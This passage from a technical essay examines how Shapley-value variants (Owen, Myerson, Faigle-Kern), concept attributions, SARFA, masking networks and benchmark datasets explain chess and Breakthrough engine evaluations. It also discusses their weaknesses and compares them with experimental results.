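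Jullum and colleagues prove that treating a group of pieces as one unit gives the same result as adding up the pieces' separate Shapley values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. The second condition isn't needed when missing pieces are taken off the board. The first rules out any interaction between pieces in different groups, so it would fail in almost any chess position, if only because the probability scale creates interactions.

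### Owen's value: credit the groups, then their members

A merged player's value doesn't show how much each member contributed. In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a solution in which the groups first divide the total among themselves as merged players, and each group then divides its share among its members. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends this method for fraud detection when several warning signs come from the same source of evidence, and notes that the results can differ substantially from an ungrouped calculation.

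Let L be the set of groups, B the group that contains piece i, and U the union of the groups in T. Owen's value is

$$\sum_{T\subseteq L\setminus\{B\}}\ \sum_{S\subseteq B\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(|L|-|T|-1)!}{|L|!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(|B|-|S|-1)!}{|B|!}\,\bigl[v(U\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(U\cup S)\bigr]$$

This is an average over orders, like the Shapley value, but it uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. With the queen and bishop as a group, four orders are left. The queen and bishop each add 1 in one of the four, so each gets 1/4. The knight subtracts 1 in two of them, so it gets −1/2.

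Grouping the queen with Black's knight instead gives the queen 1/4, the knight −1/4 and the bishop 0. The bishop gets 0 because it always joins when the queen and knight are both present or both absent, and it can't create a mate in either case. Owen's value therefore depends on which pieces are grouped together. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) points out that it equals the Shapley value if every piece is its own group. The two are also equal if all the pieces form a single group. Any other grouping can change the values.

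Owen's value needs far fewer evaluations than a full Shapley calculation. With 30 pieces in six groups of five, it uses 5,824 distinct coalitions instead of about a billion, so an engine taking 0.1 seconds for each could evaluate them all in under 10 minutes. It would also be easy to try, since recent versions of the SHAP software include it, according to Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*. They warn that its usefulness depends critically on how someone draws the groups. For images, they find that common methods, including cutting them along horizontal and vertical lines, break basic consistency requirements. Splitting a chessboard into a queenside and a kingside would be a similar shortcut, and it would separate a bishop on b2 from the queen on g4 that attacks g7 with it.

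A group can include pieces from both sides. An ordinary Shapley calculation often uses boards where only one side has a queen. If the two queens form a group, Owen's value measures every other piece's contribution with either both queens on the board or neither. The same could be done for rooks and other pieces of equal value. This would keep material more even on most of the boards used in the calculation, but it appears to be untested.

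### Myerson's value: credit pieces that are linked

Owen's method puts each piece in exactly one group, which is awkward on a chessboard because a queen on d3 may form one battery with a bishop on c2 and another with a rook on d1. In 1977 the economist Roger Myerson proposed a value for players who can cooperate only if they are linked in a graph, either directly or through other players who are present. If a coalition falls into several unconnected parts, its worth is the sum of what each part can achieve alone. Myerson's value is the Shapley value calculated with these new worths.

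The result depends heavily on the links:

| Links | Queen | Bishop | Knight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen–bishop only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Queen–bishop and queen–knight | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Queen–knight and bishop–knight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is badly wrong. Its graph doesn't connect the knight to the other pieces, so the calculation treats the knight as unable to stop the mate, and the values add up to 1 even though White has no mate. A program could easily produce this graph with a simple rule that links pieces only when one attacks or protects the other. The bishop protects the queen, but the knight neither attacks nor protects either of them. The knight matters because it guards h7, the square they are aiming at. A better rule would also link pieces that act on the same square, which gives the second row and the ordinary Shapley values.

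Some models have an obvious graph, such as the bonds between atoms in a molecule. GStarX, a method from 2022, uses a value related to the Shapley value to explain neural networks that work on such graphs. Jullum and colleagues say that methods relying on a graph aren't generally applicable, because they assume that the features' contributions follow the graph's structure.

Myerson's graph is also hard to apply to chess because it is fixed, while a bishop, rook or queen is linked to different pieces depending on what stands in between. In Spinnato's example with the white pawn on f4, the rook on f3 attacks Black's king only when the pawn is gone. A fixed graph would either leave out that link or include it even when the pawn blocks the file. A program could redraw the graph for every reduced position, but the result would no longer be Myerson's value.

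### Faigle and Kern's value: some pieces must come first

In 1992, Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern published a version of the Shapley value for games in which some players can join only after others. It averages each player's marginal contributions over the joining orders that obey this restriction. On a board, the restriction could represent one piece supporting another.

Suppose the bishop must join before the queen, because the queen can't safely go to h7 without it. That leaves three possible orders. In one of them, the queen adds 1 and the knight subtracts 1. The bishop never adds anything. The queen therefore gets 1/3, the bishop 0 and the knight −1/3. Many chess players would like this result, because it credits the queen and treats the bishop as support. But if the queen must join before the bishop, the bishop gets the 1/3 and the queen gets 0. Which of the two gets the credit therefore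 depends on an ordering rule chosen before the engine evaluates anything.

If the knight must be added after both attackers, the queen and bishop get 1/2 each and the knight gets −1, which equals its leave-one-out value. A possible justification for this rule is that a defender has nothing to do until there is a threat.

In Go, the game record gives the order in which the stones were played. If each stone must be added after all the stones played before it, only that order is possible, and a stone's value is the change in evaluation when it is added. Without captures, every reduced position would have occurred in the game, apart from whose turn it was. This avoids most unfamiliar boards and is close to how commentators look at the change in evaluation after each move. But a stone gets no credit for anything that only later stones make possible. The stone that completes a shape gets all of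 the shape's value, which is the dependence on order that Shapley's average was designed to remove.

### Who draws the groups, and do they last?

Jullum and colleagues write that there is "no gold standard for grouping features" and suggest grouping by type or by statistical dependence. In chess, grouping by type would put all of White's pawns together, even if some protect the king and others are about to promote on the far side of the board. Statistical dependence would group pieces that often appear together in games, such as a castled king's rook and the pawns near it. Neither method groups pieces by whether they cooperate in the position being explained.

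*Shapley Sets* (2023) proposes finding the groups from the function itself, by splitting it into parts that don't interact. Merging such groups causes no conflict. But in the running example all three pieces interact, so they form a single group with a total of 0, which explains nothing. On a full board scored in probabilities, nearly all the pieces would probably end up in one group. Zheng and colleagues' measures also accept groups that mostly act together, but they require knowing the interactions first. Someone who has already evaluated every coalition may not need the groups to save time.

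A strong player could choose the groups, but the explanation would then depend partly on what that player already believed about the position, and another player might group the pieces differently. Ten pieces can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, so someone could often find a grouping that supported the conclusion they preferred. Jullum and colleagues suggest calculating several explanations with different groupings. If a knight had a large negative value in all of them, readers could be more confident that the value wasn't a result of the grouping.

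Some groups also disappear quickly. White's battery ends as soon as the queen leaves the diagonal. A pawn chain usually lasts longer, because pawns can't move backwards and can change files only by capturing. Go chains are even more durable. Stones don't move, so a chain can only grow, join another chain or be captured.

This matters when a program uses piece values to explain a move. Suppose it groups the queen and bishop before the move but not after, and v stays the same for every coalition. The knight's value would change from −1/2 to −1/3, and a commentator might say the move had made the knight less effective. To avoid this, the program should use the same groups for both positions, even if a player would no longer recognise them in the second.

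## Do other features or other methods explain a position better?

Players are more likely to explain a position by saying that White has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) or that Black's king is exposed than by listing the pieces. A Shapley calculation can divide credit among ideas like these, so that nobody has to take pieces off the board or decide how to group them. Other methods still assign credit to pieces, but some measure each piece's effect on a single move, and others hide pieces from a neural network instead of removing them.

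### Concepts instead of pieces

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, calculated Shapley values for chess concepts. They used Stockfish 14.1, which still had a handwritten evaluation as well as a neural network. The handwritten evaluation was a sum of 13 concepts, including material, mobility and king safety:

$$f(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{13} c_i(s)$$

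Here c_i(s) is the score for concept i in position s. If a missing concept counts as 0, concept i adds c_i(s) whichever other concepts are present, so its Shapley value is c_i(s). Reading off the terms of the handwritten evaluation is therefore enough to explain it.

The network has no such terms. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore took 100,000 random positions, calculated the 13 concepts for each, and looked for the weighted sum of concepts that best predicted the network's score. They defined v(S) as R², the share of the variation in scores that the concepts in S account for.

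| Concept | Neural network | Handwritten evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Seven others together | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Sum | 0.749 | 1.000 |

"Winnable" reduces the score in endgames that are hard to win, such as those where each side has one bishop and the bishops are on opposite colours. "Imbalance" rewards certain combinations of pieces, mainly a pair of bishops.

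These values describe 100,000 positions together and don't explain any one of them. Material has the largest value because positions differ a lot in material. In a position with equal material, material explains none of White's advantage.

King safety has a small value for the network. In positions where the two evaluations disagreed, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the handwritten one often exaggerated the danger of an immediate attack by a queen or rook. The network seems to evaluate king safety by some other rule, so the small value applies only to Stockfish's old formula for it.

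By the efficiency axiom, each column should add up to the share of variation that all 13 concepts explain. The handwritten evaluation is exactly the sum of its concepts, so its column should add up to 1, and it does. The network's column adds up to 0.749, but the paper reports that the concepts explain less than half of the variation.

#### What a missing concept means

The gap may come from how a missing concept is defined, which the paper doesn't specify. A concept could be dropped and the weights fitted again, or it could be set to zero with the original weights kept. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) describes the sampling method as starting from a baseline such as all zeros and adding one feature at a time, which suggests the second option. With every concept at zero, the formula predicts the same constant for every position. If that constant is far from the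 average score, R² at this baseline is negative, and the values add up to more than the share explained.

Refitting the weights for each coalition can change the Shapley values a lot when concepts are correlated. Suppose an evaluation depends only on material, and mobility has a correlation of 0.8 with material because a side with more pieces usually has more moves. If the program refits the weights, mobility alone explains 0.8², or 0.64, of the variation. It adds 0.64 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.32, and material's is 0.68. If the program keeps the original weights, mobility gets 0 and material gets 1. The conditional and replacement value functions disagree in the same way.

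No one can switch these concepts off independently on a board, because they depend on the same pieces. Capturing a bishop changes the material, may break up a bishop pair, and often affects mobility, threats and king safety. White can't have an extra queen without the mobility that comes with it. Winnable is even harder to separate, because it corrects a score that comes mostly from the other concepts. If material is removed but winnable is kept, the formula corrects for an advantage that is no longer in the score.

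Unlike removing pieces, setting a concept to zero in a formula never produces an illegal board. But the resulting v(S) doesn't correspond to any position a player could look at.

Pálsson and Björnsson also estimated the value of each type of piece from the difference in the number of pieces each side had. Most of the network's values were close to those in chess books but slightly lower. This method doesn't remove any pieces, because it compares positions that already differ in material. However, it gives the usual value of a bishop, not the value of the bishop on c2.

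### Training a network without a concept

A concept can also be absent because a network never sees it in training. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tried this with six concepts. For each concept, they trained Stockfish's network from scratch without any position that showed it. The new network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the data.

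They measured the loss of strength in Elo points, the units of chess ratings:

| Concept missing from training | Loss of strength (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
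| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last concept, a control expected to be irrelevant, had an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The bishop pair mattered about twice as much as the knight pair, which agrees with chess books.

This experiment avoids evaluating boards with pieces missing, but it doesn't fully remove the concept. A network trained without any positions where only one side had a queen still valued the queen only about half a pawn less than the other networks did, so it must have learned most of the queen's value from other positions. Pálsson and Björnsson warn that discarding positions may also have removed other useful concepts that tend to occur in them.

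Calculating Shapley values this way would also be impractical, because every coalition of concepts would need its own network. Six concepts would require 64 networks, and Stockfish's 13 would require 8,192. The results would measure each concept's importance over many games, not in a particular position.

#### Whether a network represents a concept

The experiment was mainly meant to test concept probing, a method that many researchers use and that needs less computation. A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from a network's internal activity. If its predictions are accurate, the network contains information about the concept, although it may not use that information to choose moves.

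Probe accuracy correlated with the loss of strength at between 0.68 and 0.73, depending on the type of probe. Probes were nearly as accurate for the knight pair as for the bishop pair, although the two differ in importance. The correlation rose to between 0.83 and 0.92 when Pálsson and Björnsson instead used the drop in accuracy between the normal network and the one trained without the concept.

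They recommend this second measure, but six concepts are too few to be confident that it is an improvement. With six data points, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.73, and about 0.4 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92. The second measure also requires retraining the network, after which one could measure the loss of strength directly.

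### How one piece affects one move

A player choosing a move may care less about a piece's share of the evaluation than about why the engine ranks that move first. SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), a method that Puri, Verma and colleagues published in 2020, addresses this question.

SARFA removes one piece at a time, as a leave-one-out calculation does, but compares the engine's scores for all the available moves. It first converts the scores into probabilities P that add up to 1, with better moves getting higher probabilities. Let s be the original position, s′ the position without the piece, and â the move the engine chose in s. The formula is

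$$\Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a),\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D_{\mathrm{KL}}},\qquad \text{saliency}=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Δp is the fall in the chosen move's probability when the piece is removed. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. SARFA applies it only to the other moves, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. If removing the piece changes the other moves' relative probabilities, D_KL rises and K falls. The saliency is high only if both Δp and K are high, meaning that the piece matters to the chosen move in particular.

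Here is an example with three available moves and invented probabilities:

| Piece removed | Chosen move | Second move | Third move | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| Knight that supports the chosen move | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Rook that also affects the other moves | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Queen that helps all three moves equally | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

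The queen gets zero even though losing it would probably lose the game. That is reasonable for SARFA's purpose, because the queen gives White no reason to prefer one of these moves to another. A Shapley value for the evaluation would give the queen a large share.

In the position where Black's knight on f6 prevents mate on h7, White has to play another move. If the knight is removed, White should take on h7 instead, so the other move's probability falls sharply and SARFA gives the knight a high saliency. If the queen or bishop is removed, White still can't mate, so SARFA gives neither piece any credit for the threat. If a second black knight on g5 also guards h7, SARFA gives both knights zero, as the leave-one-out value does.

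Removing the piece that makes the chosen move also causes a problem. The move becomes impossible, so its probability falls to zero whatever the reason for playing it. Pálsson also points out that SARFA can't properly show why an empty square matters. A rook may be strong because no pawn stands on the squares in front of it, but there is nothing on those squares to remove.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA by giving chess puzzles to players rated between 1600 and 2000. According to Pálsson, players who saw SARFA's highlights found the right move more often and faster than those who saw highlights from other methods. This is more direct evidence of usefulness than any available for piece-level Shapley values. But the highlights explained the engine's chosen move, which was also the solution, so they may have worked as hints. Testing whether the players learned anything would require new puzzles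 without highlights.

In 2021, Fritz and Fürnkranz studied how SARFA behaves with different chess engines and in different kinds of position, and proposed changes to correct some of its weaknesses.

### Hiding pieces instead of removing them

In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) argue that removing pieces is the wrong approach in chess. Such methods assume that a slightly changed input is still close to the original, but adding or removing one piece can completely change a chess position, so the piece's contribution is hard to isolate. Hammersborg and Strümke still accept that it is useful to ask which pieces someone needs to see to choose the right move.

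Their method trains two networks together. One, the mask network, looks at the whole board and decides what to hide. The other chooses a move from what remains. The board has 768 entries, one for each combination of the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece (six types in two colours). For each entry s_i, the mask network outputs a probability P_i that the entry stays visible. A random number X_i between 0 and 1 then decides whether it does:

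$$m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } X_i<P_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{and the second network receives } m_i s_i$$

The training loss penalizes wrong moves and, less heavily, the sum of all the P_i. The mask network therefore learns to hide whatever the second network doesn't need. After training, the probabilities form a map of the board that shows which pieces matter for the move.

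Training a strong chess network from scratch takes about 12 million games, by one estimate that Hammersborg and Strümke cite. They reduce the data needed by training the second network to imitate one from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project. For each position, Leela's network gives a probability for every move, which carries more information than the single move someone played in a game.

The method has a clear advantage over removal. The second network learns from boards with hidden pieces, so they are not unfamiliar to it.

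#### What the guarantee covers

Hammersborg and Strümke claim that if the mask network hides a piece, the second network cannot get that information. This guarantee applies only to the second network, which is a copy of Leela's. Leela's own network still receives the whole board as input and may choose the same moves on a different basis.

The guarantee is also weaker than it seems, because the mask network sees every piece and can pass on information through which pieces it shows. Suppose it learned to show White's pawn on a2 only when White can mate on h7. The second network could then learn to take on h7 whenever that pawn is visible. It would play the right move, but the map would highlight an irrelevant pawn and hide the pieces that create the mate. The penalty might encourage this, because it is smaller for showing one pawn than for showing the queen, the bishop and the pieces around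 Black's king. Nothing in the design prevents this, though that doesn't mean the networks did it.

Earlier positions could reveal information too. Leela's networks receive the last eight positions of the game, and a piece hidden on the current board would usually be visible on the previous one. If the copy also receives those positions, the mask has to cover all of them.

The map also depends on the size of the penalty. A larger penalty hides more of the board but usually makes the moves less accurate, so someone must decide how much accuracy to give up. When two pieces are redundant, the choice between them can be arbitrary. With black knights on f6 and g5, seeing either one is enough to know that White has no mate. Showing both adds to the penalty, so the map could give full importance to one knight and none to the other, whereas their Shapley values would be equal.

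The map can't show how important empty squares are either. All 12 entries for an empty square are 0, and hiding a 0 leaves it at 0. Only the penalty for visible entries then affects the square's probabilities in that position, so they don't show whether the square needed to be empty.

### Testing explanations on checkmates

The dataset in *Check Mate* lets researchers score explanations against a known answer. It contains 30 million positions from Lichess games, split almost equally between no check, check and checkmate. Each position comes with maps of the board that mark the squares relevant to its classification.

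A neural network learned to tell the three classes apart with 99% accuracy. Mücke and Pfahler then applied several explanation methods to it and compared the results with the maps. The table gives one minus the correlation between each method's results and the maps, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no relationship.

| Method | No check | Check | Checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
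| Input times gradient | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Saliency map | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

All the methods except the first use gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in the input. The experiment included no Shapley method.

Removing one feature at a time matches the checkmate maps almost perfectly. Both methods treat a piece as important if the position is no longer checkmate without it, so any network that classifies the reduced boards correctly would give a close match.

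The gradient methods had a harder task. In one checkmate, they all highlighted White's king and the black queen attacking it, but gave little weight to two pawns that are also essential to the mate. A black pawn on f4 guards one escape square, and White's own pawn on g2 blocks another.

*Check Mate* nevertheless names integrated gradients as the closest method for checkmates. That ranking comes from two other measures, which depend on the size of the values as well as their pattern. For example, integrated gradients had a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the maps, and the removal method had 10.2. Multiplying all of a method's values by the same number would change its distance but not the relative importance of the pieces, so correlation is a better measure for comparing pieces.

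The other two classes provide little evidence about methods that assign credit to pieces. For positions without check, the maps mark every square the opponent controls, and many of these are empty. Any method that works by removing pieces, including a Shapley method, gives the empty squares zero credit.

The checkmate maps would also be an unfair way to compare Shapley values with leave-one-out values. Suppose a mate needs a queen and at least one of two bishops that guard the same escape square. Removing either bishop alone leaves the mate intact, so the map marks only the queen. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the queen and 1/6 for each bishop. A scoring program would count the bishops' credit as an error, although removing both would prevent the mate. If every piece that matters is essential, both methods would match the map perfectly, because they would give the essential pieces equal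 values.

### A direct comparison in Breakthrough

Pálsson and his supervisor, Yngvi Björnsson, included Shapley values in a 2021 comparison that used Breakthrough, a board game in which each player tries to get a piece to the opposite side. Pieces move one square forward, straight or diagonally, and capture diagonally. There are no kings or checks, so a normal position stays legal when a piece is removed.

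The researchers trained a network similar to AlphaZero's on 630,000 games against itself, on a board five squares wide and six long. They then ranked the pieces by importance to the network's evaluation, using several methods. Occlusion removes one piece at a time, so it produces leave-one-out values. LIME evaluates many boards with different pieces missing and fits a weighted sum to the results, using the weights as piece values. Shapley value sampling adds the pieces in random orders.

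In the first test, the program removed the piece that each method ranked most important to the player about to move, then played the game out to see who won. It repeated this with the piece ranked least important. The test used 10,000 starting positions in nine groups, from clearly losing to clearly winning. The table shows how often the player to move won, giving each group equal weight in the average.

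| Ranking method | Most important piece removed | Least important piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (leave-one-out) | 32% | 47% |
| LIME | 33% | 53% |
| Shapley value sampling | 33% | 54% |
| Integrated gradients | 34% | 46% |
| Gradient | 44% | 51% |

The player won 50% of the games when nothing was removed. Each average has a sampling error of roughly half a percentage point, so the first three methods were about equally good at finding the most important piece. The differences for the least important piece are too large to be due to chance.

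Occlusion's poor result there is surprising, because it ranks pieces by the effect of removing them one at a time, which is exactly what this test measures. If the network evaluated the reduced boards correctly, occlusion should have been hard to beat. A likely reason is that each piece's rank depends on a single reduced board, so one bad evaluation can put the wrong piece last. Shapley sampling and LIME use many boards, so some of the errors cancel out.

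Players won more often after losing the piece that Shapley sampling ranked last. Pálsson suggests that this may have helped them avoid zugzwang, in which a player would rather not move but has to. This explanation seems doubtful, because an extra piece usually gives a player more spare moves. Some of these pieces may instead have been in the way of others.

#### Removing several pieces

The second test started from positions where the player to move was slightly ahead. The program gradually removed that player's pieces, starting with the ones each method ranked lowest. LIME and Shapley sampling kept the win rate high the longest, while occlusion and the plain gradient did noticeably worse.

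Redundancy probably explains much of occlusion's weakness here. When two pieces guard the same square, occlusion ranks both as unimportant, so the program may remove both early and lose the game. Shapley sampling gives them credit. The test therefore supports using Shapley values to decide which group of pieces a player can do without, but it doesn't show that they are better for judging the loss of one piece.

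LIME's success suggests that the benefit comes from using many reduced boards rather than from Shapley's axioms. Tsai and colleagues' Faith-Shap paper shows that Shapley values are the piece values that give the best-fitting sum when the boards have particular weights. LIME fits the same kind of sum with different weights, and its values generally don't satisfy the efficiency axiom.

In one example from the study, White was to move and could win with two advanced pieces. Shapley sampling and LIME gave a black defender on b4 much more importance than occlusion did, because without it White would have had more ways to win. But White was already winning, so losing the defender would make little difference to the evaluation.

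#### Finding the winning piece

The third test left everything on the board during play and measured how much importance each method had given, four turns earlier, to the piece that eventually won the game, counting both players' turns. LIME and Shapley sampling gave it the most importance, and occlusion gave it little.

This is good evidence that Shapley values can point to something useful, but there may be a simpler explanation. Four turns before the end, the winning piece has usually advanced a long way. Any method that favours advanced pieces would do well, even if it ignored the rest of the position.

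Pálsson and Björnsson collected data that can help check this. They trained another model to predict each method's piece values from eight facts, such as the piece's row and whether another piece supported it, and calculated how much each fact contributed to the predictions. The piece's row accounted for 65% of the total contribution for Shapley sampling and 36% for occlusion. Whether the piece had support accounted for 1% and 2%, respectively.

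The Shapley values in this game depended mostly on how far a piece had advanced, while the leave-one-out values varied more with the rest of the board. This is to be expected, because Shapley values average over boards with many pieces missing, and a piece's own position is the main thing that stays the same across those boards. Ranking the pieces by row alone and repeating all three tests would show how much the Shapley calculation adds.

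This comparison did not include SARFA or Hammersborg and Strümke's masks, and all the pieces in Breakthrough move the same way. A similar experiment in chess would be straightforward for the legal boards, because an engine can continue a game from any of them. Spinnato's examples would be a natural place to start. An engine could play out each position after removing the piece with the lowest Shapley value, then do the same for the piece with the lowest leave-one-out value, and compare the results.
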